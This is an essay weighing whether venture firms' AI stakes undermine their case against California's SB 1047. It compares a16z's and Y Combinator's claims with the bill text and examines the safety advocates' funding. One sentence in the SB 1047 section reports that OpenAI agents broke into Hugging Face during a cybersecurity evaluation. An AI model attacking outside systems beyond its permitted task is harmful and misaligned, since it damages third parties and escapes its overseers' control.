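# Do venture capitalists' financial stakes undermine their opposition to AI safety regulation?

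## What venture investors stand to gain or lose, and what a motive can prove

Venture capital firms raise money from large investors and put it into young companies in return for shares. In recent years they have put much of it into artificial intelligence (AI), and some have led the opposition in the United States to laws that would impose safety duties on AI developers. The most prominent is Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded in 2009. It fought SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed such duties on developers of the costliest AI models. Y Combinator, which buys small stakes in very new startups and coaches their founders, also opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

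Critics say the firms were protecting their shares. They are alleging a conflict of interest, meaning that what the firms stood to gain or lose could have swayed their judgement. Doubting the firms for that reason is an argument from interest, the inference that a claim deserves less belief because the person making it profits if others accept it. The strength of that inference depends partly on what the firms own and partly on how much we can learn about a claim's truth from the motive behind it.

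### How a venture firm earns its money

A venture firm collects a yearly fee, usually about 2% of the money it manages, and keeps part of the profit, usually about 20%, when it sells shares at a gain. The best-known firms can often get more. In *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform*, George and Raghuram (2026) put a16z's fifth fund for mature companies at $8.5 billion. At 2%, a fund of that size would bring the firm $170 million a year in fees, regardless of how its companies performed.

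The larger rewards come from the profit share, which depends on one or two successes making up for the many startups that return little. One fund at the New York firm Thrive Capital grew to about $3.7 billion through its investments in OpenAI and SpaceX, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Thrive Capital's first investor letter shows how completely OpenAI has come to define it*.

This arrangement rewards risk because a fund can lose no more on a company than it paid for the shares, but can get back a hundred times that amount if the company succeeds. If the company's product injures strangers, the fund's loss is still limited to what it paid, and the strangers bear the remaining losses unless a court or a statute makes the company pay. Safety laws are largely an attempt to shift those losses back onto companies. A venture firm therefore has a financial reason to dislike such laws even where they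 would do more good than harm, whatever the character of its partners.

### What the firms own

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) gave its own figures in a letter of 2 August to Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047: over $35 billion in committed capital, and funds with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers. The firm has grown a great deal since. It raised over $15 billion more in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and TechCrunch's *The Venture Firm That Ate Silicon Valley Just Raised Another $15 Billion* put its total at more than $90 billion under management. (That measure normally includes gains on shares the firm already holds, which committed capital leaves out, so the two totals overstate the growth.)

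Its best-known AI holding is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Converge Digest listed a16z among the firms that co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, which valued the company at $852 billion. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied $110 billion of the round, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Explosive Growth Fuels Record-Breaking $122B Investment Round* (2026). That leaves at most $12 billion, or about 1.4% of the company, for a16z and all the other investors combined. By November, OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

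Two of a16z's smaller bets have also paid off. SpaceX bought Cursor, a coding tool, and Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza* put the combined value of the two deals to the firm at over $8 billion. Outsiders can't compile a complete account of the firm's investments because its public list omits companies that haven't given permission for disclosure.

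Y Combinator spreads its money more thinly. YesPress' *Y Combinator and the 90-Day Bet That Rewired How Startups Get Built* (2026) reports that the firm's standard deal is $500,000 for a 7% stake and a right to further shares, that it has funded more than 5,000 companies, and that about 90% of those in its spring 2025 intake worked on AI. But the blogger John Gruber, quoted by Willison (2026), cited an unnamed source as saying that Y Combinator owns about 0.6% of OpenAI, a stake worth over $5 billion at the lab's $852 billion valuation. The sourcing is thin, but if the figure is right, this one stake is worth as much as 10,000 of the firm's standard $500,000 investments.

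### How a safety law would change the value of those shares

Regulation would hurt venture investors most directly by adding compliance costs to the companies they own shares in. Audits, safety plans and legal advice cost a ten-person company nearly as much as a large one, and a16z argued to Wiener that big software companies have many lawyers on staff while startups must hire outside counsel. Liability is a second, less predictable cost. If developers are liable for damage that others do with their models, later investors will pay less for the developers' shares.

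Some of a16z's companies already face claims of harm. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of the firm, surveys 18 of a16z's investments, including AI companion apps linked to suicide. Johnston chose the most notorious cases, so the survey does not represent the whole portfolio. It does show that some of the companies face a substantial risk of liability, though more under consumer-protection law than under a law about catastrophic risks.

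Many startups adapt an open-weight model instead of training their own from scratch. Anyone may download and modify the trained parameters of such a model, which people in this debate often call open source. If a law made developers less willing to publish these models, the startups would lose a cheap input. Legal duties can also reduce a fund's return, because the fund takes its profit when it sells, and a buyer who would inherit those duties along with a startup will offer less for it. For a firm with shares in a hundred AI companies, a fall in prices across the sector may well matter more than any compliance costs.

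Not every safety law would cost every venture firm money. A rule that burdens small developers helps their larger competitors, so a firm with stakes in both would lose on one and gain on the other. For example, a hypothetical firm with $6 billion in startups and $4 billion in a leading lab would lose $180 million if a rule cut the startups' value by 3%. If the same rule raised the lab's value by 5%, the firm would gain $200 million there and come out ahead. With a 4% rise, it would gain only $160 million and lose money overall. An outsider who does not know the size of each stake cannot tell whether the firm would gain or lose.

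Some firms' interests are tied much more closely to the labs. Menlo and Lightspeed each held about $25 billion of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, after its stock-market launch in November 2026, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*. A firm with that much in one lab could profit from rules that only well-funded developers can meet. This is less true of a law that imposes duties only on the largest developers, because the lab would also bear the cost of complying. As for a16z, the $122 billion round closed about twenty months after the letter to Wiener, so it is more relevant to the firm's incentives in 2026 than to its reasons in 2024.

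### The investors' reply

The firm answers its critics by saying that its interest is no secret and is the same as that of startups. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called startups "Little Tech", to distinguish them from the largest technology companies, and wrote that their political work serves only to defend Little Tech. They warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry or firm shapes rules for its own benefit, often to keep out competitors. They argued that dominant companies use their influence in government to secure rules that block newcomers.

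The firm can fairly claim to have been open about its interests. Its letter to Wiener sets out its AI holdings in the second paragraph. After the veto, Martin Casado, the a16z partner who had argued most forcefully against SB 1047, told an audience: "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" He added that investors should have a voice in the debate but should not drive it (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). *The Little Tech Agenda* is less open and never describes the firm's holdings, though it does object to a tax on unrealised gains partly on the grounds that it would kill the venture capital industry.

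The claim that the interests coincide is weaker. It holds fairly well for a small company that fears legal bills or depends on open-weight models, but it is hard to apply to OpenAI. In its recommendations for the national AI action plan, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that all recent cutting-edge AI products had come from startups and not from Big Tech incumbents, which can only be true if OpenAI counts as a startup. Most companies in Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio are small, but a few large ones may account for much of its value. The firm also does not always oppose the largest technology companies. Its *AI for startups*, which invokes Little Tech, is a joint statement with Microsoft.

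In *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, Karpf (2024), who studies digital politics at George Washington University, argued that a16z opposes Big Tech only where it competes with the firm's portfolio companies, and is happy to have it buy those same companies. Andreessen and Horowitz do list blocked acquisitions among their grievances. But founders profit from a sale too, so this complaint doesn't show that the firm's interests differ from theirs. The startups that lose are the ones left to compete with a buyer that has just grown larger, and *The Little Tech Agenda* doesn't mention them. Karpf's essay establishes that the agenda suits the portfolio, but Karpf sometimes writes as if this also proved the policies are bad, which it doesn't.

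The investors use the same kind of argument against their opponents. In *The Precautionary Empire*, published by a16z, McCune (2025) charged that the groups pressing for AI rules often have backers with a vested interest in slowing competitors, and called this a case of "Baptists and bootleggers". The phrase comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who in 1983 used laws against Sunday liquor sales to explain how regulation wins support. Baptists wanted the laws on moral grounds, bootleggers wanted them because closed shops sent them customers, and politicians could please the bootleggers while citing the Baptists' moral reasons.

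The "bootleggers and Baptists" theory helps explain why laws pass, but not whether they are good, since the bootleggers' profits have no bearing on whether Sunday drinking does harm. The theory also fits coalitions against a law, where academics who worry about open research can supply the principle and investors the money. As evidence that rules protect incumbents, McCune cites the closure of more than a thousand small banks since the Dodd-Frank financial reform of 2010. The mechanism is plausible, but the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, so the count does not show how many closures the law caused.

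### What a motive can prove

Venture investors' financial stakes can make their word weaker evidence, but don't prove them wrong. People who would say the same thing whether or not it was true give their listeners little information by saying it. But whether a bill would drive startups out of California depends on the bill and the startups, and the answer would be the same if a16z sold every share tomorrow.

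Some illustrative figures show how little. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that a bill is harmful on balance. An investor who would lose money under it opposes it with probability 0.95 if it is harmful and 0.80 if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the reader who hears the investor object should now believe that the bill is harmful with probability

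(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 54%.

A disinterested expert opposes the bill with probability 0.80 if it is harmful and 0.20 if it is not, so the expert's opposition is much stronger evidence that the bill is harmful.

| What the reader hears (illustrative) | Probability of hearing it if the bill is harmful | Probability if it is not | Belief that the bill is harmful, from 50% |
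|---|---|---|---|
| Investor opposes the bill | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% |
| Disinterested expert opposes it | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Investor supports it, against interest | 0.05 | 0.20 | 20% |

An investor's objection to a bill is still evidence against it. Concluding that a bill must be good because a16z opposes it repeats the fallacy.

How much each opinion counts as evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is about 1.2 for the investor and 4 for the expert. It would take roughly eight such investors, each judging independently, to match one expert. In practice they do not judge independently, because they own shares in the same companies and talk to one another. When a16z told Wiener that the bill had drawn concern from "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem", the number of objectors was weaker evidence than it seemed, since the developers had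 money at stake as well.

In the last row, an investor's support counts as strongly as an expert's, but only if we know that the bill would cost the investor money. It may not cost a firm with a large stake in a leading lab anything, so that firm's support could be as self-interested as another firm's opposition. A lab's support for rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to meet could be self-interested in the same way.

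Investors' knowledge is a reason to discount their opposition less. Unlike most academics, they see startups' budgets and hear from founders why they chose one state or one model over another. A firm that used this knowledge candidly would object less often to harmless bills. If the chance of such an objection fell from 0.80 to 0.40, the firm's opposition would raise the reader's estimate of the chance that a bill is harmful from 50% to 70%. The best sign of candour would be a record of accepting some rules that cost the firm money.

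All of these figures concern testimony, where the listener has only the speaker's word. But readers can check some arguments for themselves. If a firm writes that a bill's duties apply to small companies, a reader can read the bill, and then the firm's motive no longer matters to that question. Motive matters most for claims that nobody can yet check, such as forecasts of how many founders would leave the state.

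### Evidence from medicine

Researchers have measured how far money shifts conclusions best in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). At the second ratio, if 50 in 100 studies with other funding reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 in 100 sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the evidence for the first result as moderate in quality and for the second as low.

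Poor technique does not seem to explain the gap, since the sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the standard checks miss an industry bias. They thought it could enter through the framing of the question, selective reporting of results and "spin" in the conclusions, among other ways (Medical Xpress, 2017). Part of the gap may have a more innocent explanation, since companies have reason to pay for trials of products they expect to succeed.

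The effect probably runs in the same direction in policy advocacy, but its size does not carry over. The illustrative investor above is four times as likely as the disinterested expert to oppose a harmless bill, a far larger shift than anything in the Cochrane figures. But a larger effect would not be surprising, because medical researchers work under protocols and peer review, and a firm writing to a senator does not. However, readers know that a lobbying letter is advocacy and can discount it, which they often fail to do with a journal article.

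A smaller result, from six papers, is the most useful for judging advocacy. When industry had paid for a study, its conclusions agreed with its own results less often (a ratio of 0.83, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.98). Readers could catch some of the bias in those studies by comparing the summary with the data, just as they can check a claim about a bill against the bill's text.

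## California's SB 1047: the investors' claims checked against the bill

Anyone can check most of the investors' claims about SB 1047 against the bill's text. But Senator Wiener amended the bill several times between February and August 2024, so a claim could be wrong about one version and right about another.

### What the bill required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The bill would have required these developers to follow a written safety protocol, be able to shut down the models they controlled, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing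 a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

The state attorney general could sue a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty for a first violation was at most 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, so a developer that spent $100 million on that computing power would face a penalty of at most $10 million.

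Most of the investors' claims date from June and July and concern an earlier version of the bill. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, contains that version. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Nathan Calvin wrote on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, lists the later changes. In the table, "derivative" means a copy of a covered model, modified or not.

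| Provision | Text of June and July | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost | Covered only if the fine-tuning also cost over $10 million |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Yearly report on compliance | Certified under penalty of perjury | Signed statement with no perjury clause |
| Shutdown | Covered models, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
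| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency |

### Would the bill have covered startups?

In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (19 June 2024), Anjney Midha, then a partner at a16z, set out the firm's case to founders. He argued that better algorithms would soon let cheaper models match the abilities of a 10^26-operation model, so the threshold would cover many more developers. That doesn't follow, because a model that needs fewer operations falls below the threshold. Better algorithms would have left more models with those abilities outside the bill.

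In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, published on 1 July, Wiener (2024) answered that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups". Andreessen Horowitz replied in its letter of 2 August that even early-stage startups routinely had training costs above $100 million. It cited several that had raised more than that from investors, but the bill counted the computing cost of training a single model. The firm also counted three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning, and the developers had trained all three from scratch.

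The firm had a stronger case on fine-tuning. Under the July text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became a developer regardless of what it spent, and the new division could have lowered that limit from 2027. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, as the bill's two main thresholds imply, 3 × 10^25 would have cost about $30 million. Few startups spent that much on fine-tuning, but cheaper computing or a lower limit could have made the rule apply to more of them. Wiener fixed this within two weeks of the letter by adding a $10 million spending minimum. The firm was wrong that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, because the original developer stayed responsible for lightly modified copies.

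It was also right that training runs were growing fast. At the rate it cited, a factor of 4.1 a year, a developer who had reached 3 × 10^25 operations would pass 10^26 in about ten months. Some young, well-funded companies would probably have crossed both thresholds within a few years. If OpenAI counts as a startup, as a16z has implied elsewhere, the bill did cover startups, but it would not have covered the typical company in either firm's portfolio.

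### Could developers have gone to jail for failing to foresee misuse?

Y Combinator organised a letter that roughly 140 startups signed, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. The letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The clause behind this warning required a senior officer to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms the model might cause and how well the safety protocol guarded against them.

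Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement, and that a mistaken prediction is not perjury. Andreessen Horowitz conceded that this was "generally correct". But it objected that officers would be swearing to guesses and could be prosecuted for omitting a remote danger, so they would list every danger their lawyers could think of.

Y Combinator's claim was false, but the perjury clause was poorly suited to forecasts about a new technology, and investors were not its only critics. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, an article in Andrew Ng's newsletter, asked how developers could swear they had met requirements when leading researchers disagree about what those requirements mean. Ng also runs a venture fund. Wiener removed the clause in August, which left only the existing law against filing false documents with a public agency.

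### Would it have banned open source?

Y Combinator's letter said the shutdown and testing rules "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Midha said the legal risks would leave American open-source research "completely crushed". The bill did not forbid developers from publishing a model's weights, but the worry was that nobody can shut down a model once other people have downloaded it.

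Wiener said a recent amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession, but the text was less clear than he claimed. Andreessen Horowitz correctly pointed out that the July version limited the duty to derivatives the developer controlled, but set no such limit for covered models themselves. A court would probably have excused the developer anyway, because a downloaded copy counted as a derivative, and the final text added the limit for covered models.

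Open-weight developers had a more serious problem because the bill would have made them responsible for what other people did with their models. They could not have released a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would enable critical harm, yet anyone can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights with a little fine-tuning. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection backed the bill, but wrote in its June analysis that "it is not clear" that an original developer could guarantee safety under those conditions.

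The final text required reasonable care instead, and it excluded harms that the developer's model had not materially enabled. It could still have led a company such as Meta to keep its most capable models closed. Supporters would answer that a model that could help someone build a biological weapon should stay closed. The investors could fairly have said that the bill would discourage some open releases of the most capable models. But in September 2025, a year after the veto, McCune still listed "banning open source" among the bill's proposals on a16z's website.

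### Would companies have left California?

Y Combinator argued that the bill would give developers a "massive incentive" to leave California, because companies elsewhere would escape the burden. Midha predicted that most startups would have to relocate. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters, so a lab could avoid the bill only by giving up the state's market.

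Andreessen Horowitz objected that the bill contained no such condition, and the final bill's definition of a developer does not mention California. The firm argued that courts presume state laws don't apply outside the state, so a developer could avoid this one by leaving California. That point is legally arguable, and Wiener could have settled it by writing the condition into the bill. But the argument gives little support to Midha's prediction, because most startups had no duties under the bill to avoid by leaving.

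The firm's evidence was thin as well. It cited tech job losses in San Francisco and San Jose between 2022 and 2023, before the bill existed, and decisions by Apple and Meta to hold back AI products in the European Union. Withholding products is a real drawback of regulation, but it is different from moving away. The investors' own trade body, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024), reported that over 850 Californian AI startups had raised $31 billion so far that year, although a16z described the state as a difficult place to run a business.

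### Which way the errors ran

All of the investors' errors made the bill look broader or harsher than it was, as you would expect given their financial stake. In *Lies and deception*, Shakeel Hashim and Garrison Lovely concluded that a16z and its allies had put their profits ahead of the truth. The direction of the errors doesn't prove that, because advocates of every kind tend to err in their own favour, and people with no AI shares made some of the same mistakes. For example, Midha said that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for harm, although the bill required only "reasonable assurance", which it defined as something short of certainty. The *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and its allies, contains much the same claim.

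(The R Street letter also shares an entire sentence, word for word, with the venture capital association's. Legislators who received both had less independent testimony than it appeared.)

It counts more heavily against the investors that they repeated errors after the text had changed or Wiener had corrected them. On 6 August NVCA told the Assembly that developers must "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. That wording comes from the April draft, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and Wiener had dropped it by 5 June. a16z was also more careful with Wiener than with founders. Its chief legal officer's letter to him conceded the point about perjury and did not call the bill a ban on open source, so the firm could evidently describe the bill accurately to a reader who knew the text.

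The bill's supporters also overstated their case. Wiener wrote that the attorney general could sue only if "a catastrophe then occurs". By Calvin's account, the text at that time allowed civil penalties even for violations that had caused no harm, and under the final text an imminent threat was enough. Hashim and Lovely dismissed the shutdown complaint, relying on Wiener's word, and didn't mention the gap that a16z had found. The supporters' errors also helped their own side but were smaller, and Wiener changed the bill in response to several of the critics' objections.

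### Fei-Fei Li and the members of Congress

The investors' arguments were most persuasive when people who appeared more neutral repeated them. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the best-known AI researchers, attacked the bill in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...* (2024), published in Fortune on 6 August. She had founded a startup, World Labs, in which a16z had invested, and Hashim and Lovely reported that the article did not disclose this.

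The omission misled readers about Li's independence. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, gave Li as its example of disagreement from "civil society and the public sector". Readers would have given her opinion the weight due to a disinterested expert, when it deserved somewhat less. How much less is hard to say, since Li had academic reasons to care about open models and may well have held the same view without the investment. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Gary Marcus answered the article without raising motive, by pointing out that the bill required only "reasonable safeguards" against a short list of catastrophic harms.

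Several Democratic members of Congress from the San Francisco Bay Area also opposed the bill, including Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Nancy Pelosi, who cited Li. Senator Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) disputed Lofgren's claims that the bill addressed hypothetical risks and would drive companies away. The members also complained that the bill would make firms follow federal guidance that did not yet exist, but it only required developers to "consider" such guidance. A co-sponsor of the bill replied that the guidance did exist, but Wiener acknowledged to Lofgren that the federal standards agency had so far published only a draft.

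Critics suspected that donors had influenced this opposition. The blog Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous supporters of the bill, noted that Pelosi has many friends and donors among tech investors. It also named Ron Conway, an investor who reportedly lobbied against the bill. Conway had given $200,000 to the campaign against removing Governor Newsom from office in 2021 and had helped rally the tech industry behind that campaign.

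These facts show that investors had access and were owed favours, but not that a donation changed anyone's position. The blog itself presents much of this as guesswork. Representatives of districts full of tech workers have reason to worry about a tech bill even if nobody gives them money. Hashim and Lovely alleged, more specifically, that a16z had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. If so, the firm was paying for influence over the governor, though that doesn't prove the influence decided the veto.

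The campaign as a whole may have moved some votes. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, before the investors' main push. In August, nine senators voted against the final version, even though amendments had weakened it.

### The veto and the investors' reasons

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing the bill only partly matched the investors' objections. Like a16z, he disliked a threshold based on computing power and cost, and wanted rules aimed at how people use AI. But the investors had complained for months that the bill would reach small developers, while Newsom vetoed it partly because it covered only the largest models. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

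Astral Codex Ten called this reason insincere, saying that nobody in the debate wanted stricter rules for small models. That may be right, but the argument it criticized is reasonable and follows from Midha's point about better algorithms. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom then asked Li to help lead work on new safeguards. That gave Li, a founder of a company funded by a16z, a formal role in shaping the next bill.

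### Critics without AI portfolios, and supporters with something to lose

A reader who distrusts the investors can look to critics who do not invest in AI companies for a living. Hashim and Lovely, who were harsh on a16z, said the policy analyst Dean Ball and the journalist Timothy Lee criticized the bill in good faith. After the veto, Ball proposed splitting the bill into smaller parts, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency rules.

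More than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic supported the bill, although OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The researchers risked their standing at work, and many presumably held shares in the companies it would regulate. They were a small, self-selected part of the labs' staff, but their support is still the clearest case of people speaking against their own interest. Elon Musk's support is harder to interpret, because the bill would have covered his company xAI but might also have helped it catch up by slowing the leading labs.

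Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that such regulation was premature (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). In August, after Wiener had adopted some of the company's amendments, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" (letter quoted in TechYes). Anthropic would have had to pay to comply, which is some evidence that its support was sincere. But it already had a safety policy, so compliance would have cost it less than it would have cost a developer starting from nothing, and it endorsed the bill only after helping to rewrite it.

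Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture". If it would have protected the largest developers from competition, it is odd that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Their opposition does not refute his charge, because a company can oppose a rule that hurts its rivals more than itself, but the investors offered little evidence for the charge.

### What has happened since

A year after the veto, Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53 (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025), which has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. It does not require audits or a shutdown capability, or forbid the release of risky models.

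No exodus of the kind Midha predicted is visible so far. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, a16z raised its new funds in the month SB 53 took effect, and documented cases of startups leaving because of the law are hard to find. This counts against the claim that any regulation of developers will drive them out of the state. It is much weaker evidence about SB 1047, whose far stricter liability rules might have had effects that cannot be observed under SB 53, especially on open-weight models.

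Midha had also dismissed the safety concerns behind the bill as "largely science fiction and theoretical". In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. The harm fell far short of SB 1047's definition of critical, but the risk of AI systems attacking outside computers without instructions to do so is no longer theoretical.

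## The money behind the safety advocates

The investors were questioning their opponents' motives well before SB 1047. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen published an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, on a16z's website. Like McCune two years later, he sorted the people who warn about AI into Baptists and bootleggers. He called the Baptists "naive ideologues" and the bootleggers "cynical operators" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). He predicted that the bootleggers would get a cartel and the Baptists would get nothing.

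Andreessen then classed many of the apparent Baptists as bootleggers. He argued that AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers" and that readers should weigh their statements accordingly. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, replied that Andreessen's optimism would push up the value of AI companies too.

Both sides treated their opponents' financial interests as evidence against their position. But a safety researcher's salary doesn't show that AI is safe, just as a16z's shares don't show that a bill is good. Andreessen wrote that he would not normally question people's motives, but did so because he found the safety advocates' position so unscientific and extreme. Still, his charge should be taken as seriously as the one against his firm, and the ties between safety groups, their donors and the AI labs support it better than his essay did.

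### What a grant rewards

Much of the money behind the safety groups comes from effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with one's money and career. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of Coefficient Giving's money. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the funder has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and other causes. Pirate Wires reported that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, had received about $10 million from Coefficient Giving by July 2024.

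A grant gives a group a reason to keep its funder convinced that the problem is serious. If CAIS concluded that the risk from AI was small, it would probably have to find other donors or close. Much of a donor's influence may come from choosing whom to fund, because donors who worry about AI give money to people who already worry about it. Those people are sincere, but groups with the same donor are not independent sources, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems. The same is true of investors with shares in the same companies.

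Unlike shares, a grant does not grow when a bill passes or fails. If a safety law cut the value of a venture fund's $10 billion of AI shares by 3%, the fund would lose $300 million, and partners who keep 20% of the profit would lose up to $60 million, six times what CAIS had received from Open Philanthropy. But dollars are a poor measure of temptation, since the partners would still be rich, while a researcher whose grant ended could lose an entire income.

 

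The difference does not make a grant-funded group's support for a bill much better evidence than an investor's opposition. If the group is as predictable as the illustrative investor, its support raises a reader's confidence in the bill only as much as the investor's opposition lowered it. A legislator who heard from both would be back at even odds and would have to judge the bill by its contents.

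### Donors who own shares in the labs

The counter-charge is stronger where donors have invested in companies that safety laws would regulate. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and sat in on its board meetings without a vote, according to a New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). The article also called him the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another large donor to safety groups, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, a leading backer of effective altruism until his arrest for fraud, put about $500 million into Anthropic through his cryptocurrency businesses.

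Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047 by then, so throughout the fight over the bill, the main funder of its co-sponsor had a stake in a lab the bill would have covered. It is hard to say whether that stake was a reason to support the bill or oppose it, because the bill would have cost Anthropic money but might have cost its rivals more.

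The couple's spokesman would not name the nonprofit that received the transfer, so it is unclear whether it funds safety groups. If it does, their budgets now depend partly on Anthropic's share price. Moskovitz's public statements do not help that price. On the day the company's shares began trading, he told the Times that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing".

Much more of this money may be coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which Pollard valued at $112 billion, or 14 times what Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. Many of the company's employees have ties to effective altruism and will be able to sell most of their shares next spring. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) objected to so much wealth going to followers of one movement. People also move between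 the funder and the lab. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described leaving a research post at the funder to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model.

According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), a new fund will receive 5% of the company's shares, and Anthropic promises that none of those shares will pay for lobbying or political giving. The promise does not cover the founders' personal donations, which are likely to matter more to safety groups. A nonprofit that hopes for some of that $112 billion has a reason to criticize Anthropic less, whatever it thinks of AI laws.

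### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The most specific allegation concerns Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS. In July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the Assembly, he and his co-founders' company, Gray Swan, announced its public launch. Gray Swan sold tools for testing and securing AI models, and Pirate Wires argued that Hendrycks stood to profit from a market that his own bill would create. Pirate Wires also said that CAIS set up a lobbying arm after Senator Wiener approached it, and that the lobbying arm then wrote the bill "in all but name". Nathan Calvin, who worked for the lobbying arm, had said that it gave technical advice and that Wiener's staff made the final decisions.

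Hendrycks answered that the bill's audits would resemble an accounting firm's, checking whether a developer had done what it promised, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. Pirate Wires replied, fairly, that developers would still need test results to show the auditor, and could buy Gray Swan's tools to get them. In its statement of 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) said that it was not and would not become an auditing company, that it took no position on the bill, and that its business did not depend on the bill's provisions, but it did not deny that developers covered by the bill might have a use for its products.

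The bill covered so few developers, though, that it would have given Gray Swan only a handful of large potential customers. A few big contracts can matter a great deal to a new company, and other states might have copied the bill. But when Pirate Wires suggested that Hendrycks could gain "enormous power" over the whole sector, it assumed, without offering evidence, that Gray Swan's tools would become the standard.

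(Pirate Wires had a tie of its own. Its founder, Mike Solana, was also an executive at Founders Fund, a venture firm that invests in AI. Since readers could check most of the article against public records, this matters little.)

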